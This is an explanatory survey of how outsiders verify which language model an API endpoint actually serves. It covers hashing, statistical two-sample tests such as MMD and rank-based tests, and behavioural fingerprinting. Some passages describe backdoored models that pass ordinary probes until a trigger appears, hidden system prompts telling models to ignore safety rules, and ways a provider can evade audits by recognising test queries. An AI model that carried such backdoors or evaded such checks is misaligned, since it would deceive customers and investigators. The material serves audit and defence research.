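# Remote verification of machine-learning models in cyber forensics and why it remains immature

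## What it means to confirm a model from a distance

Remote verification of a machine-learning model means finding out which model another party is running without access to the machine or the file that holds the model. A customer who pays for a named language model faces this problem because they receive only text and can't see which model wrote it. A regulator or police unit faces it when they need to know which system gave a harmful answer, sometimes weeks later. The provider is the party that runs the model and claims which one it is, and the verifier is the outside party that checks the claim.

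A model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. Few users do this themselves; most send a request to an endpoint, the network address through which the provider answers. Providers and app developers put a system prompt, a set of instructions the user usually never sees, in front of every request. Many providers also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. This slightly changes the answers. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC* that even people who think they are talking directly to ChatGPT or Claude are using a larger system with input checks and output processing around the model.

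### With the file and without it

An investigator who holds the model file can easily confirm which model it is by comparing hashes. Developers usually save a model to a single file, and a cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short identifying string of characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words in the King James text are reduced to 64 characters by the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically recover a file from its hash or construct a second file with the same hash. The investigator therefore hashes both the file on the server and the file the developer released, and checks whether the hashes match. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough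 and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a typical way for a company to protect its own models, by keeping a read-only database of hashes offline and regularly checking the running models against it.

The method is too strict. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, even though the model computes exactly what it did before. A mismatch shows that two files differ, but not by how much.

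A remote provider can send the verifier a hash, but the hash only identifies a file and doesn't show that the file produced the answer the verifier received. Anyone with a copy of a public model can compute its hash, publish it, and then serve a model that is cheaper to run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, discusses a case of this problem. The trust would want to be sure that a developer had deployed the model it trained on the trust's data, and had not secretly trained it further on other material. The paper suggests giving the hash of the final weights to the company that rents out the computers, which would compare it with whatever the developer loads. This works because a trusted third party has access to the machine. If only the developer holds the final weights, according to the proposal, "there seems to be little the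 data trust can do". Mittelsteadt imagined a "hashing device" that would sit inside a system and periodically broadcast the hash of its code, but called it theoretical. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about what it has loaded, comes closest to it today.

Without such help the verifier has the outputs, and outputs are awkward evidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the provider's software usually draws from them at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same question. Comparing two texts proves nothing. The verifier has to compare distributions, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem in those terms. Let $P_{spec}(y|x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ the probability that the endpoint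 does. The provider is honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

for every prompt in the range the verifier cares about. Model substitution has occurred if the two differ for some prompt.

This definition assumes that the verifier can sample from $P_{spec}$, which requires a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or a trusted source of the claimed model. If the model's weights are public, the verifier can run a copy or use a host it trusts. No copy of a closed model exists outside the developer's control, so the verifier must either treat the developer's own endpoint as the reference or compare an endpoint with its own past answers, an option noted in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Comparison with past answers can reveal a change, but it can't show that the endpoint served the right model to begin with.

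The definition also demands exact equality, which an honest provider can fail. Different graphics processors, different software, and the grouping of several customers' requests into one batch all produce small numerical differences, known as inference nondeterminism. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. Where $S(x)$ is the distribution of what the service returns and $M^*(x)$ the distribution of the model in the contract, they require

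$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon,$$

with $D$ a measure of distance that both parties have agreed on and $\epsilon$ large enough to cover harmless numerical noise. This is the better definition, though it moves the difficulty into $\epsilon$. When Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with their list of security goals, they found none that covered this goal from the customer's side. A verifier today mostly has to choose the tolerance alone, and the provider can dispute it.

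### Four things "the same model" can mean

Much confusion in this field comes from people testing one claim and reporting another. The phrase "the same model" is used for at least four different claims.

The strictest standard is identical weights, with every number equal, which is what a hash checks. Outputs can't prove this, because slightly different weights might agree with the original on every prompt the verifier tried. A clean result shows only that the endpoint is consistent with the claimed weights.

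A looser claim is that the provider runs the same weights at another precision. Suppose a company rounds a published model's weights to eight bits each. The hash can no longer confirm the model, although its answers look much like the old ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is still the advertised model. Cai and colleagues list quantized versions among the possible substitutes, alongside smaller models and models from another family, and warn that quantization might unintentionally affect a model's safety. Under the definition that Zhou and colleagues use, quantization breaks the provider's promise only when it pushes the outputs past $\epsilon$. The choice of definition greatly affects a test's false-positive rate, which is how often the test reports substitution when there was none. An alarm about an eight-bit copy is correct under the first definition but may be false under the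 second. Which definition is sensible depends on what the provider advertised, and the question remains open if the provider never mentioned precision.

Someone may instead want to know whether one model descends from another, as when a company takes an existing model, trains it further, and releases the result under a new name. This matters for licences and recalls, since a flaw in the parent may survive in the child. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this question for a tester who can only send queries and knows nothing about the training data. If the test misses a descendant, a product built on a problematic parent escapes notice. The test has to look for traits that survive further training, which is nearly the opposite of looking for any difference. Finding that an endpoint serves a fine-tuned version of model A confirms the claim that it descends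 from A but refutes the claim that it is A.

The broadest claim covers the whole service: the weights, the system prompt, the documents the system looks up, the filters, and the routing rules that decide which model answers which request. A provider can change what users experience by rewriting the system prompt without touching the weights, and even a perfect check of the weights would miss this change. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) treat identifying the base model and matching system prompts as separate problems in their work on chatbots that run scams from anonymous endpoints. Identifying the base model could lead investigators to the company whose model powers the scam. Detecting that two endpoints use the same system prompt could link separate scams to one criminal network, even if nobody has seen that prompt before.

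Zhou and colleagues extend the service claim to cover billing. Their definition adds the condition $c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$, meaning that the amount charged must equal the published price for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the service processed. Models that reason before answering generate tokens that the customer pays for but never sees, often more than ten times as many as the visible answer contains, so comparing answers does not verify how many tokens the service processed.

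### What kind of provider, and how much it lets out

How hard it is to verify a model remotely depends on what the provider is trying to do. In the mildest case, a careless provider may send requests to a less loaded variant of the model when the service is busy, or update the model without telling anyone. The provider may also be a victim. Staeves and colleagues list replacing a model with a malicious one during deployment among crimes against AI systems, and a provider attacked this way believes its own false claim about the model. A careless or deceived provider has no reason to treat a verifier's questions differently from a customer's, so simple tests have a fair chance of working, and the provider may well help.

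Cost-cutting is deliberate but need not be sophisticated. Large models are expensive to run, and a provider that sells access to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, can save money by answering with the 70-billion version. Resellers add another layer. They pass requests between customers and upstream providers, and the customer sees only the reseller's word for what lies upstream. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests such resellers against reference endpoints, separates full substitution, where every request goes to the wrong model, from mixed routing, where only some do. Mixed routing is much harder to see, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose the provider sends a share $p$ of requests to the right model and the rest to a substitute whose outputs follow a distribution $P_{alt}$. The verifier sees a blend of the two,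 and the blend departs from the advertised model by

$$P_{actual} - P_{spec} = (1-p)\,(P_{alt} - P_{spec}),$$

which is the full difference between the two models shrunk by the factor $1-p$. With one request in ten diverted, the signal is a tenth of its full size. A test that compares averages typically needs about a hundred times as many samples to find a signal ten times weaker.

Carelessness and cost-cutting can look the same to someone testing a model remotely. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of nine companies serving Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed in distribution from those of Meta's released weights. That count doesn't show how many of the 11 differed because a company was saving money and how many because it had simply set something up differently.

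Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could deliberately defeat a known test. The provider keeps a list of questions that verifiers like to ask, such as public benchmark items or "What model are you?", and compares each incoming request with the list. It sends matches to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The verifier then reports no substitution, which is true only for the questions on the list. The same provider could also raise $p$ whenever the traffic starts to look like an audit. A published test with fixed prompts therefore loses much of its value against a provider that has read it.

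The other half of the problem is access, which comes in roughly four levels. Every endpoint gives text. Some also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens. These are far more useful to a verifier than text because they measure the model's output distribution directly, whereas a sampled word is a single draw from it. But the provider decides whether to release them. Of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported values for the top 20 tokens, three services for the top five, and two for a single token. Amazon's Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic reported none.

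Providers may withhold log-probabilities to protect their models rather than to hide wrongdoing, since the data that would let a customer check a model also helps others copy it. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers used log-probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, after which providers restricted the features that made this possible.

At the next level the provider cooperates. It can open its logs, let the verifier check a signed hardware report, or produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found 20 that customers or app developers can deploy alone. The other 30 need the provider, and they include every cryptographic and hardware mechanism evaluated. Among the defences meant to check that the service matches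 the contract, a customer could run only one alone, a statistical comparison of the endpoint's text with text from the reference weights. The literature search ended in June 2026, so the count is slightly out of date, but the imbalance is large and probably real. This is a problem because the providers most worth checking have the least reason to cooperate.

An investigator with physical access to the machine, rather than only remote access, may be able to recover the model itself. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this, AiP, which works on snapshots of a computer's main memory and its graphics processor's memory. It uses memory because a stored copy may be encrypted or may load from a server in another country, and because some models keep learning after installation, so that no stored copy matches the one that misbehaved. AiP first finds the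 software object that represents the whole model, then follows that object's structure layer by layer to determine what shape and size each block of weights should have. It uses those constraints to pick the right blocks out of the thousands in memory, then reassembles the model as a running program on the investigator's own computer. The tool recovered all 30 test models with 100% accuracy.

The same paper gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to check a model from a distance. The researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, so that a small mark on a picture would make the model misread it. A detection method that only queried the model found none of the backdoors, after running for roughly 150,000 to 210,000 seconds per model. A method that inspected the recovered weights took about 5,000 to 6,000 seconds and flagged the sabotaged category in every poisoned model, with a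 few false alarms. Finding a backdoor is harder than identifying a model, so the gap shouldn't carry over directly to identification. The weight-recovery technique also assumes ordinary, undisguised software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, and the largest model tested had about 94 million parameters, less than one four-thousandth as many as the biggest Llama model that Cai and colleagues mention.

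### Where the problem sits in forensics

The terms for an investigator's access to a model are not quite settled. Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, use "white box" for a system whose source code the investigator has, "gray box" for a compiled model whose memory use the investigator can watch, and "black box" for one that only returns outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the same three labels differently. Their white-box investigator has the weights and training data, and their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and configuration but not the model. A "grey-box finding" can therefore rest on memory readings under the first definition and on server logs under the second. "Black box" means much the same in both papers, and remote verification starts from that level of access.

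The idea of examining a model forensically dates from 2019. Digital forensics is the recovery and analysis of digital evidence to a standard that a court will accept, and *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed a branch of it for failures of AI systems. Its taxonomy covers training data, hardware and the surrounding application, as well as models. Three of the tasks for models are relevant to remote verification. Model authentication means checking whether the model under examination is genuine. Model identification and extraction means trying to replicate a model of unknown parameters and architecture from its behaviour, so that the replica can be studied. Model ballistics, named after the matching of bullets to guns, means identifying a model's type and who made it.

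Baggili and Behzadan considered authenticating models with watermarks, hidden marks that a developer trains into a model, but judged hashes more reliable because an adversary can tamper with or forge a watermark. That advice is sound for anyone who has the model file. They also warned that a black-box replica only approximates the original, so investigators would need to quantify its uncertainty before their findings could stand up legally.

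Edwards and colleagues, from the same university, developed the part on models and worked through an invented case in which a hospital's model for advising on surgery suddenly starts giving bad advice and patients die. One hypothesis is that somebody replaced the model outright, and the system's logs might show the command that downloaded the new one. Other hypotheses are that the model was gradually poisoned or that an innocent software update went wrong. Nearly everything the investigator does here depends on being on site. Investigators cannot seize a model that runs in the cloud, and their reliance on the cloud company makes both the evidence and its chain of custody less credible. They can only "interrogate" the model, sending it various inputs and analysing the outputs to obtain a fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour by which to recognise it. Edwards and colleagues offered this as a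 direction to explore and left the exact methods to later work.

Seven years after the founding paper, investigators with full access seem to be in a fairly good position. Staeves and colleagues rated how well existing techniques can answer the questions that arise in AI investigations, and "Was the model replaced during deployment?" was one of the easier ones. Investigators can obtain and analyse the relevant traces with established methods. These traces are the deployment pipeline, the hosting agreements, the packaged software and the compressed model files, and the provider or its hosting company normally holds all of them. Staeves and colleagues observe that when the model itself is beyond reach, usage and billing records may be the only evidence left. Such records are little help in detecting substitution, since a provider that lies about its model will presumably bill for the model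 it claims to run.

They also object that the 2019 definition limits the field to failures, which leaves out cases where an AI system worked as intended but still matters as evidence. Substitution is often such a case, since the cheaper model may answer perfectly well under another model's name.

"Infancy" is a fair summary of how forensic researchers describe AI forensics. Baggili and Behzadan called the domain "ill-defined" in 2019, and Edwards and colleagues called it a "novel research field" in 2022. Schneider and Breitinger wrote in 2023 that its techniques "still need to be developed". In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun found a fair amount of work, but it was scattered, with methods that "remain immature relative to the stakes" in a field that is "still young". These remarks concern AI forensics as a whole, and some of its techniques, such as copying a model's weights and hashing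 them, are already mature.

The criticism applies most strongly to remote verification. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out black-box preservation, in which an investigator preserves evidence with access only to inputs and outputs, as especially underdeveloped. They say it lacks model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration, retrieved documents and serving set-up that produced it. In their example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves the transcripts and the version name that the service reported, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can keep testing the endpoint, but it cannot show that the model it is testing is the one that gave the advice.

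## Comparing text outputs with a trusted copy

A verifier who has a trusted copy of the claimed model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, then compare the outputs. The provider doesn't have to help and may never know about the test. Verifiers can't get a trusted copy of a closed model, so most research on this method concerns companies that host open models such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

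Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. Write $P$ for the reference model's output distribution and $Q$ for the endpoint's, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the verifier picks prompt $x$. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ \pi(x)\,P(y|x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y|x) \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \pi(x)\,P(y|x) \neq \pi(x)\,Q(y|x)$$

Under $H_0$ the endpoint and the reference behave identically on every prompt the verifier might pick, and under $H_1$ they differ on at least one. The verifier keeps $H_0$ unless the samples would be very unlikely under it, with the threshold set in advance. At the usual threshold of 5%, the test wrongly flags one honest endpoint in twenty, which is a lot if nearly all endpoints are honest. The test's power is how often it reports a substitution when there was one. A test with a power of 30% misses seven substitutions in ten, so a clean result is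 only weak evidence that the model was not substituted.

### Measuring the gap between two piles of text

Answers rarely repeat, so counting how often each one appears is not a workable way to compare the remote model with the trusted copy. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than $10^{250}$ different answers of 50 tokens. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) instead measures how similar the two models' answers are.

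In the main experiments, the prompts are 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, each 100 characters long, and the model has to continue the paragraph. The verifier collects about ten continuations per prompt from the endpoint and as many from the reference, for a total of 250 from each, and cuts them all off at 50 tokens. Both must use the same temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words.

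Next the verifier needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues use a very simple one that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The score counts the positions where two outputs have the same token, whereas the Hamming distance counts the positions where they differ. If every word were one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" would score three. Answers to different prompts score zero.

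The kernel goes into the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, the second is the average between two from the endpoint, and the third is the average between one answer from each. The terms cancel if the same model produced all the answers, because answers from different sources are then as similar as answers from the same source. If two different models produced them, answers from the same source tend to be more similar, so the MMD is above zero.

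Chance alone can produce a gap, so the verifier has to know how large that gap would be. The verifier can estimate this with a permutation test, which mixes the 500 answers, splits them at random into two new piles, computes the MMD again, and repeats this many times. The new piles differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD as large as the original, the verifier rejects $H_0$. Gao and colleagues mostly used a method that requires more sampling, drawing both piles from the reference 1,000 times, but shuffling gave similar power in the experiments where they tried it.

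The longer preprint of the same work, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), explains that the simple kernel misses some differences because it compares only how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens appear together. For example, one model might write AA or BB with equal probability, and another AB or BA. Both write A in each position half the time. All three averages in the formula therefore equal 1, and the MMD is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, although the two models never give the same answer. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but Gao and colleagues prefer the simple one because it usually finds the differences that occur in practice with far fewer samples.

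### What the test catches

At about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. The median hides a great deal of variation. The preprint breaks the results down by model, with the full-precision weights as the reference:

| Model | Power against an 8-bit copy | Power against a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 93% |
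| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 89% |
| OLMo 7B | 36% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 24% | 63% |

The false-positive rate for these models was between 4% and 7%. The test's power for Gemma, 6%, falls within that range, so the test can't detect eight-bit rounding in that model. The power was 79% and 8% for two successive Llama releases of the same size, so a verifier has to measure it for each model, even when the models are similar.

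Many endpoints return plain text rather than tokens, so the verifier has to compare characters, which is harder. When Gao and colleagues switched from comparing tokens to comparing characters, their test's power to detect an eight-bit Llama 3 8B fell from 79% to 30%. Taking fifty samples per prompt instead of ten raised it to 96%.

Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect. The character test always detected a model from a different family. It did worse within the Llama family, with power as low as 53% when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 replaced the 70-billion one. This weakness matters because a provider who wanted to save money might substitute a smaller model from the same family. The token test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

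Gao and colleagues then ran the audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024. Their criteria were fairly lenient. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from the output of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy, at a stricter cut-off of 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of the tests to fail. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models and Amazon's for three, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

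The audit's distances don't establish whether anyone was cheating. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but its continuations were also more alike than they should have been, which a different sampling setting could explain. The MMD is also only a moderate guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

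### Ranking one answer at a time

Gao and colleagues use the reference model only to generate text. A verifier who has the weights can also calculate the probability that the reference model assigns to any text, including text from the endpoint. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases a different test on this calculation.

The verifier sends a prompt to the endpoint once and generates 100 answers to it with the reference model. It then gives each answer a score called the log-rank. To compute it, the verifier finds each token's rank among the reference model's candidates for that position (1 for the most likely, 2 for the next and so on), takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer. The verifier records where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores as a number $r$ between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs the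 claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and its values should spread out evenly over many prompts. Values that cluster, for instance because the endpoint often outputs tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, suggest that the endpoint runs a different model.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. The verifier sorts the values from smallest to largest. With $n$ prompts and perfectly even spacing, the $i$-th value, $r_{(i)}$, would sit at $e_i = (2i-1)/2n$, and the statistic adds up the squared distances from those places:

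$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - e_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

This arrangement moves the work to the verifier's own computer, which has to produce 10,000 answers for an audit of 100 prompts. The provider sees only 100 requests, and these can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and asked each one once. Such questions stand out less in a log than ten copies of the same Wikipedia snippet would.

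To compare tests, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to the substitute from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. Against a 4-bit Gemma 2 9B, the ranking test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. The lead was smaller for Mistral (0.59 against 0.50) and negligible for Llama 3.2 3B (0.64 against 0.63). Both tests easily detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with the ranking test scoring 0.86 or higher. But on 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the ranking test scored 0.049, which is chance level for a test with a 5% false-positive rate. A better statistic does not solve the problem when the substitute's output is almost identical to the original's.

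The MMD test always rejected the copy of Mistral 7B served live by Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, while the ranking test rejected it 19% of the time. The MMD test rejected it so often because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which put every character one position too far left for the kernel's comparison. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate dropped to 21%. A verifier who had run only the MMD test would have accused the provider of serving the wrong model because of a formatting quirk.

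### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose now that a provider sends a fraction $q$ of requests to a substitute $R$ and answers the rest honestly. The effect on the MMD is easy to work out, because the MMD is also a squared distance between two averages. Write $\mu_P$ for the reference model's averages (how often each token appears at each position, for each prompt), and $\mu_R$ and $\mu_Q$ for those of the substitute and the endpoint. The endpoint's answers are a blend, so $\mu_Q = (1-q)\mu_P + q\mu_R$, and

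$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \lVert q(\mu_P - \mu_R) \rVert^2 = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R).$$

Detecting a provider that diverts one request in ten takes a hundred times as many samples as detecting one that diverts every request, because the squared gap is a hundredth of its full size and the squared gap that arises by chance falls only in inverse proportion to the number of samples. If 250 answers were enough to catch a provider that replaced the model completely, catching one that diverts a tenth of its traffic would take around 25,000, and at $q = 1\%$ it would take 2.5 million.

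The main obstacle is that 25,000 requests, many of them repeats, are hard to pass off as normal customer traffic. Money matters less, since the most expensive Wikipedia audit that Gao and colleagues ran cost $0.14, and a hundredfold increase brings that to about $14. The ranking test faces the same increase in requests. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts it needs grows in inverse proportion to the squared distance between the observed spread of ranks and an even one. That squared distance also shrinks by $q^2$.

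The square law does have a way out. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, point out that it applies to tests that look for a shift in an average. A verifier can instead watch for individual answers that the claimed model would almost never write, which they call tells. If a share $t$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one with probability $1-\delta$ is

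$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q\,t}.$$

The number of requests needed to see a tell (an answer the honest model rarely gives) grows with $1/q$, not $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the share of requests the provider diverts to the substitute. If half of the substitute's answers are tells and the provider diverts 10% of requests, 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing one. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over those 60 requests, the honest model may produce a tell no more than about once in 1,200 answers. Only some pairs of models differ enough for this. When they are too similar, Zhang and colleagues show that no test of any kind can improve on $1/q^2$ growth.

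Their own audit asks endpoints for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. In a simulation with 17 commercial and open models, 80 requests gave an 85% chance of detecting a provider that diverted 30% of its traffic to another model. That figure excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because the two models were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related, so the audit can therefore miss a provider that substitutes a cheaper model from the same family. Tests that ask about facts also struggle to detect substitution when it affects a small share of traffic. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. A single round of its testing reached 95% detection only when 34% to 75% of traffic, depending on the pair, went to a substitute of similar standing. A second round lowered the required share to between 22% and 55%.

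### Honest providers that look guilty

These comparisons assume that an honest endpoint matches the reference exactly. But hosts choose their own temperature, cut off improbable words, penalise repetition, or add a default system prompt, usually without telling anyone. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged the right model 97% to 100% of the time when it ran at a different temperature from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies serving the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, and they attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software.

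Researchers disagree about whether such alarms are false. Zhu and colleagues count sensitivity to the temperature as an advantage, since a customer who sets the temperature should find out if the host ignores that setting. Zhang and colleagues treat a change of temperature as out of scope because a provider that bills by the token earns nothing extra from it. Both positions make sense for different purposes, but someone who wants to know which model is running needs a test that doesn't react to the temperature.

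*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, takes this problem most seriously. It replaces the single honest distribution with a whole set of them, and an endpoint passes if it fits any one. The test scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model finds it, compared with how surprised the model would expect to be by its own writing:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

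Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution. Unusual settings on an honest host shift all the scores together, so the test first picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. If a substitute model answers a few of the requests, those answers stand out. The test counts the answers with $z$ above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would explain. To set that limit, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and used the least favourable one.

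The false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest. With 200 requests, 10% of them sent to a substitute model, the test's power depended heavily on the pair of models and the length of the answers. When the older Qwen3.6-27B stood in for Qwen3.8-27B, the test caught it 33% of the time from answers of at most 30 tokens and 69% of the time from longer ones. When a cheaper model from the same family stood in for Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 89% and 100%. The MMD and ranking tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of the cases tried at the 10% substitution rate. These results come from a rival test's developers, who had to adapt the older tests, but the square law also predicts a detection rate of roughly zero.

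The way a host serves a model can evidently hide a substitution as well as imitate one, which should worry anyone planning to rely on the new test. When the older Qwen model came from its developer's own platform, with default settings and longer answers, the test never caught it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The test had caught the same substitute 69% of the time with 200 requests when it came from another host.

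### Which questions to ask

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of statistic. In *Model Equality Testing*, the MMD test detected an eight-bit copy of one model 11% of the time with English Wikipedia snippets and 100% of the time with French or Spanish ones. This difference would have been hard to predict, and a verifier who tested only in English would usually have missed the copy.

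The 2026 paper *Trust from afar* compares a trusted copy of GPT-2, an early language model that is very small by today's standards, with fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions, and with "adaptive" ones that adjust their behaviour to the test. Its main finding is that the number of queries, or challenges, the verifier needed depended mainly on the kind of challenge and much less on what had happened to the model. One responder switched models to pass challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of material exposed it. A backdoored model passed every ordinary set of prompts, then failed on the first query that took its trigger into account.

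The second case is less encouraging than it sounds, because a verifier who can write a probe with the trigger in mind already knows a good deal about the backdoor. The model had passed every probe written without that knowledge. GPT-2 is also very different from today's commercial models, so the query counts probably don't transfer to them. The lesson about prompts, however, matches what Gao and colleagues saw in larger models.

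*Trust from afar* also holds that no statistical test can by itself rule out a provider that switches models when an audit begins. If the provider can recognise the audit and serves the genuine model until it ends, every answer the verifier collects comes from $P$. The test uses only those answers, so it flags this provider exactly as often as it flags an honest one, which is 5% of the time at the usual cut-off. Collecting more samples or using a better kernel does not help distinguish the two providers.

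The argument requires that the provider can recognise the audit. This is the best reason to prefer single, ordinary questions, which a verifier can spread over weeks and send through a real customer's account. The provider then has to guess which requests are part of the audit, and every wrong guess leaves evidence. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be hard to recognise, but acknowledge that they haven't tried it against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Even a well-hidden audit covers only the account and weeks it sampled, and a provider could treat other customers differently.

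Cai and colleagues concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They looked at providers that quantize the model, swap in a smaller one, divert requests at random, or recognise benchmark questions. Tests on text needed many queries and failed against the subtler substitutions. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing couldn't identify quantization, and asking a model what it is doesn't reveal its size, version or precision. Zhu and colleagues cite these two failures as reasons for leaving certain methods out of their own comparison. Cai and colleagues also found that, on production services, inference nondeterminism defeats methods that use log-probabilities.

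"Fundamentally" seems too strong for some of these cases. With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total, API-TAIL caught models from a different family between 54% and 96% of the time when those models answered only one request in twenty. The verdict does hold for an eight-bit copy, or for a provider that knows when it is being watched. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that isolate the running code and can report what was loaded. They found that these slowed the service only modestly. *Trust from afar* proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response that ties it to a model the provider has committed to in advance. Either remedy would cover the answers customers receive as well as those a verifier requests, but the provider has to agree to install it.

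## Recognising a model by its behaviour

A verifier who compares an endpoint with a trusted copy can test only one claim at a time. If the test fails, the verifier knows that the endpoint isn't running the claimed model, but not which model it is running. Someone investigating an anonymous scam chatbot has no claim to test. In both situations, the verifier can try to recognise the model by its fingerprint, which requires labelled samples from known services but no weights.

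### Building a library of fingerprints

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced a procedure that many later methods resemble. The procedure is intended for security testers, who can attack an application more effectively once they know which model it uses, but verifiers can use it equally well.

The verifier first chooses the probes, which are the questions to send. A good probe draws different answers from different models, yet the same model answers it in much the same way whatever system prompt or temperature the provider has set. Write $v(q)$ for model $v$'s answer to question $q$, $s(v(q))$ for its answer when the provider runs it in set-up $s$, and $d$ for a distance between answers. The verifier wants

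$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(v(q),v'(q))\big]\ \text{large} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(v(q)),s'(v(q)))\big]\ \text{small}.$$

Requests that a model should refuse are useful for identifying it, because models word their refusals differently and a system prompt rarely changes the wording. Pasquini and colleagues also tried questions about a model's training, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that switch between languages. They kept eight prompts that worked well together from about 50 candidates.

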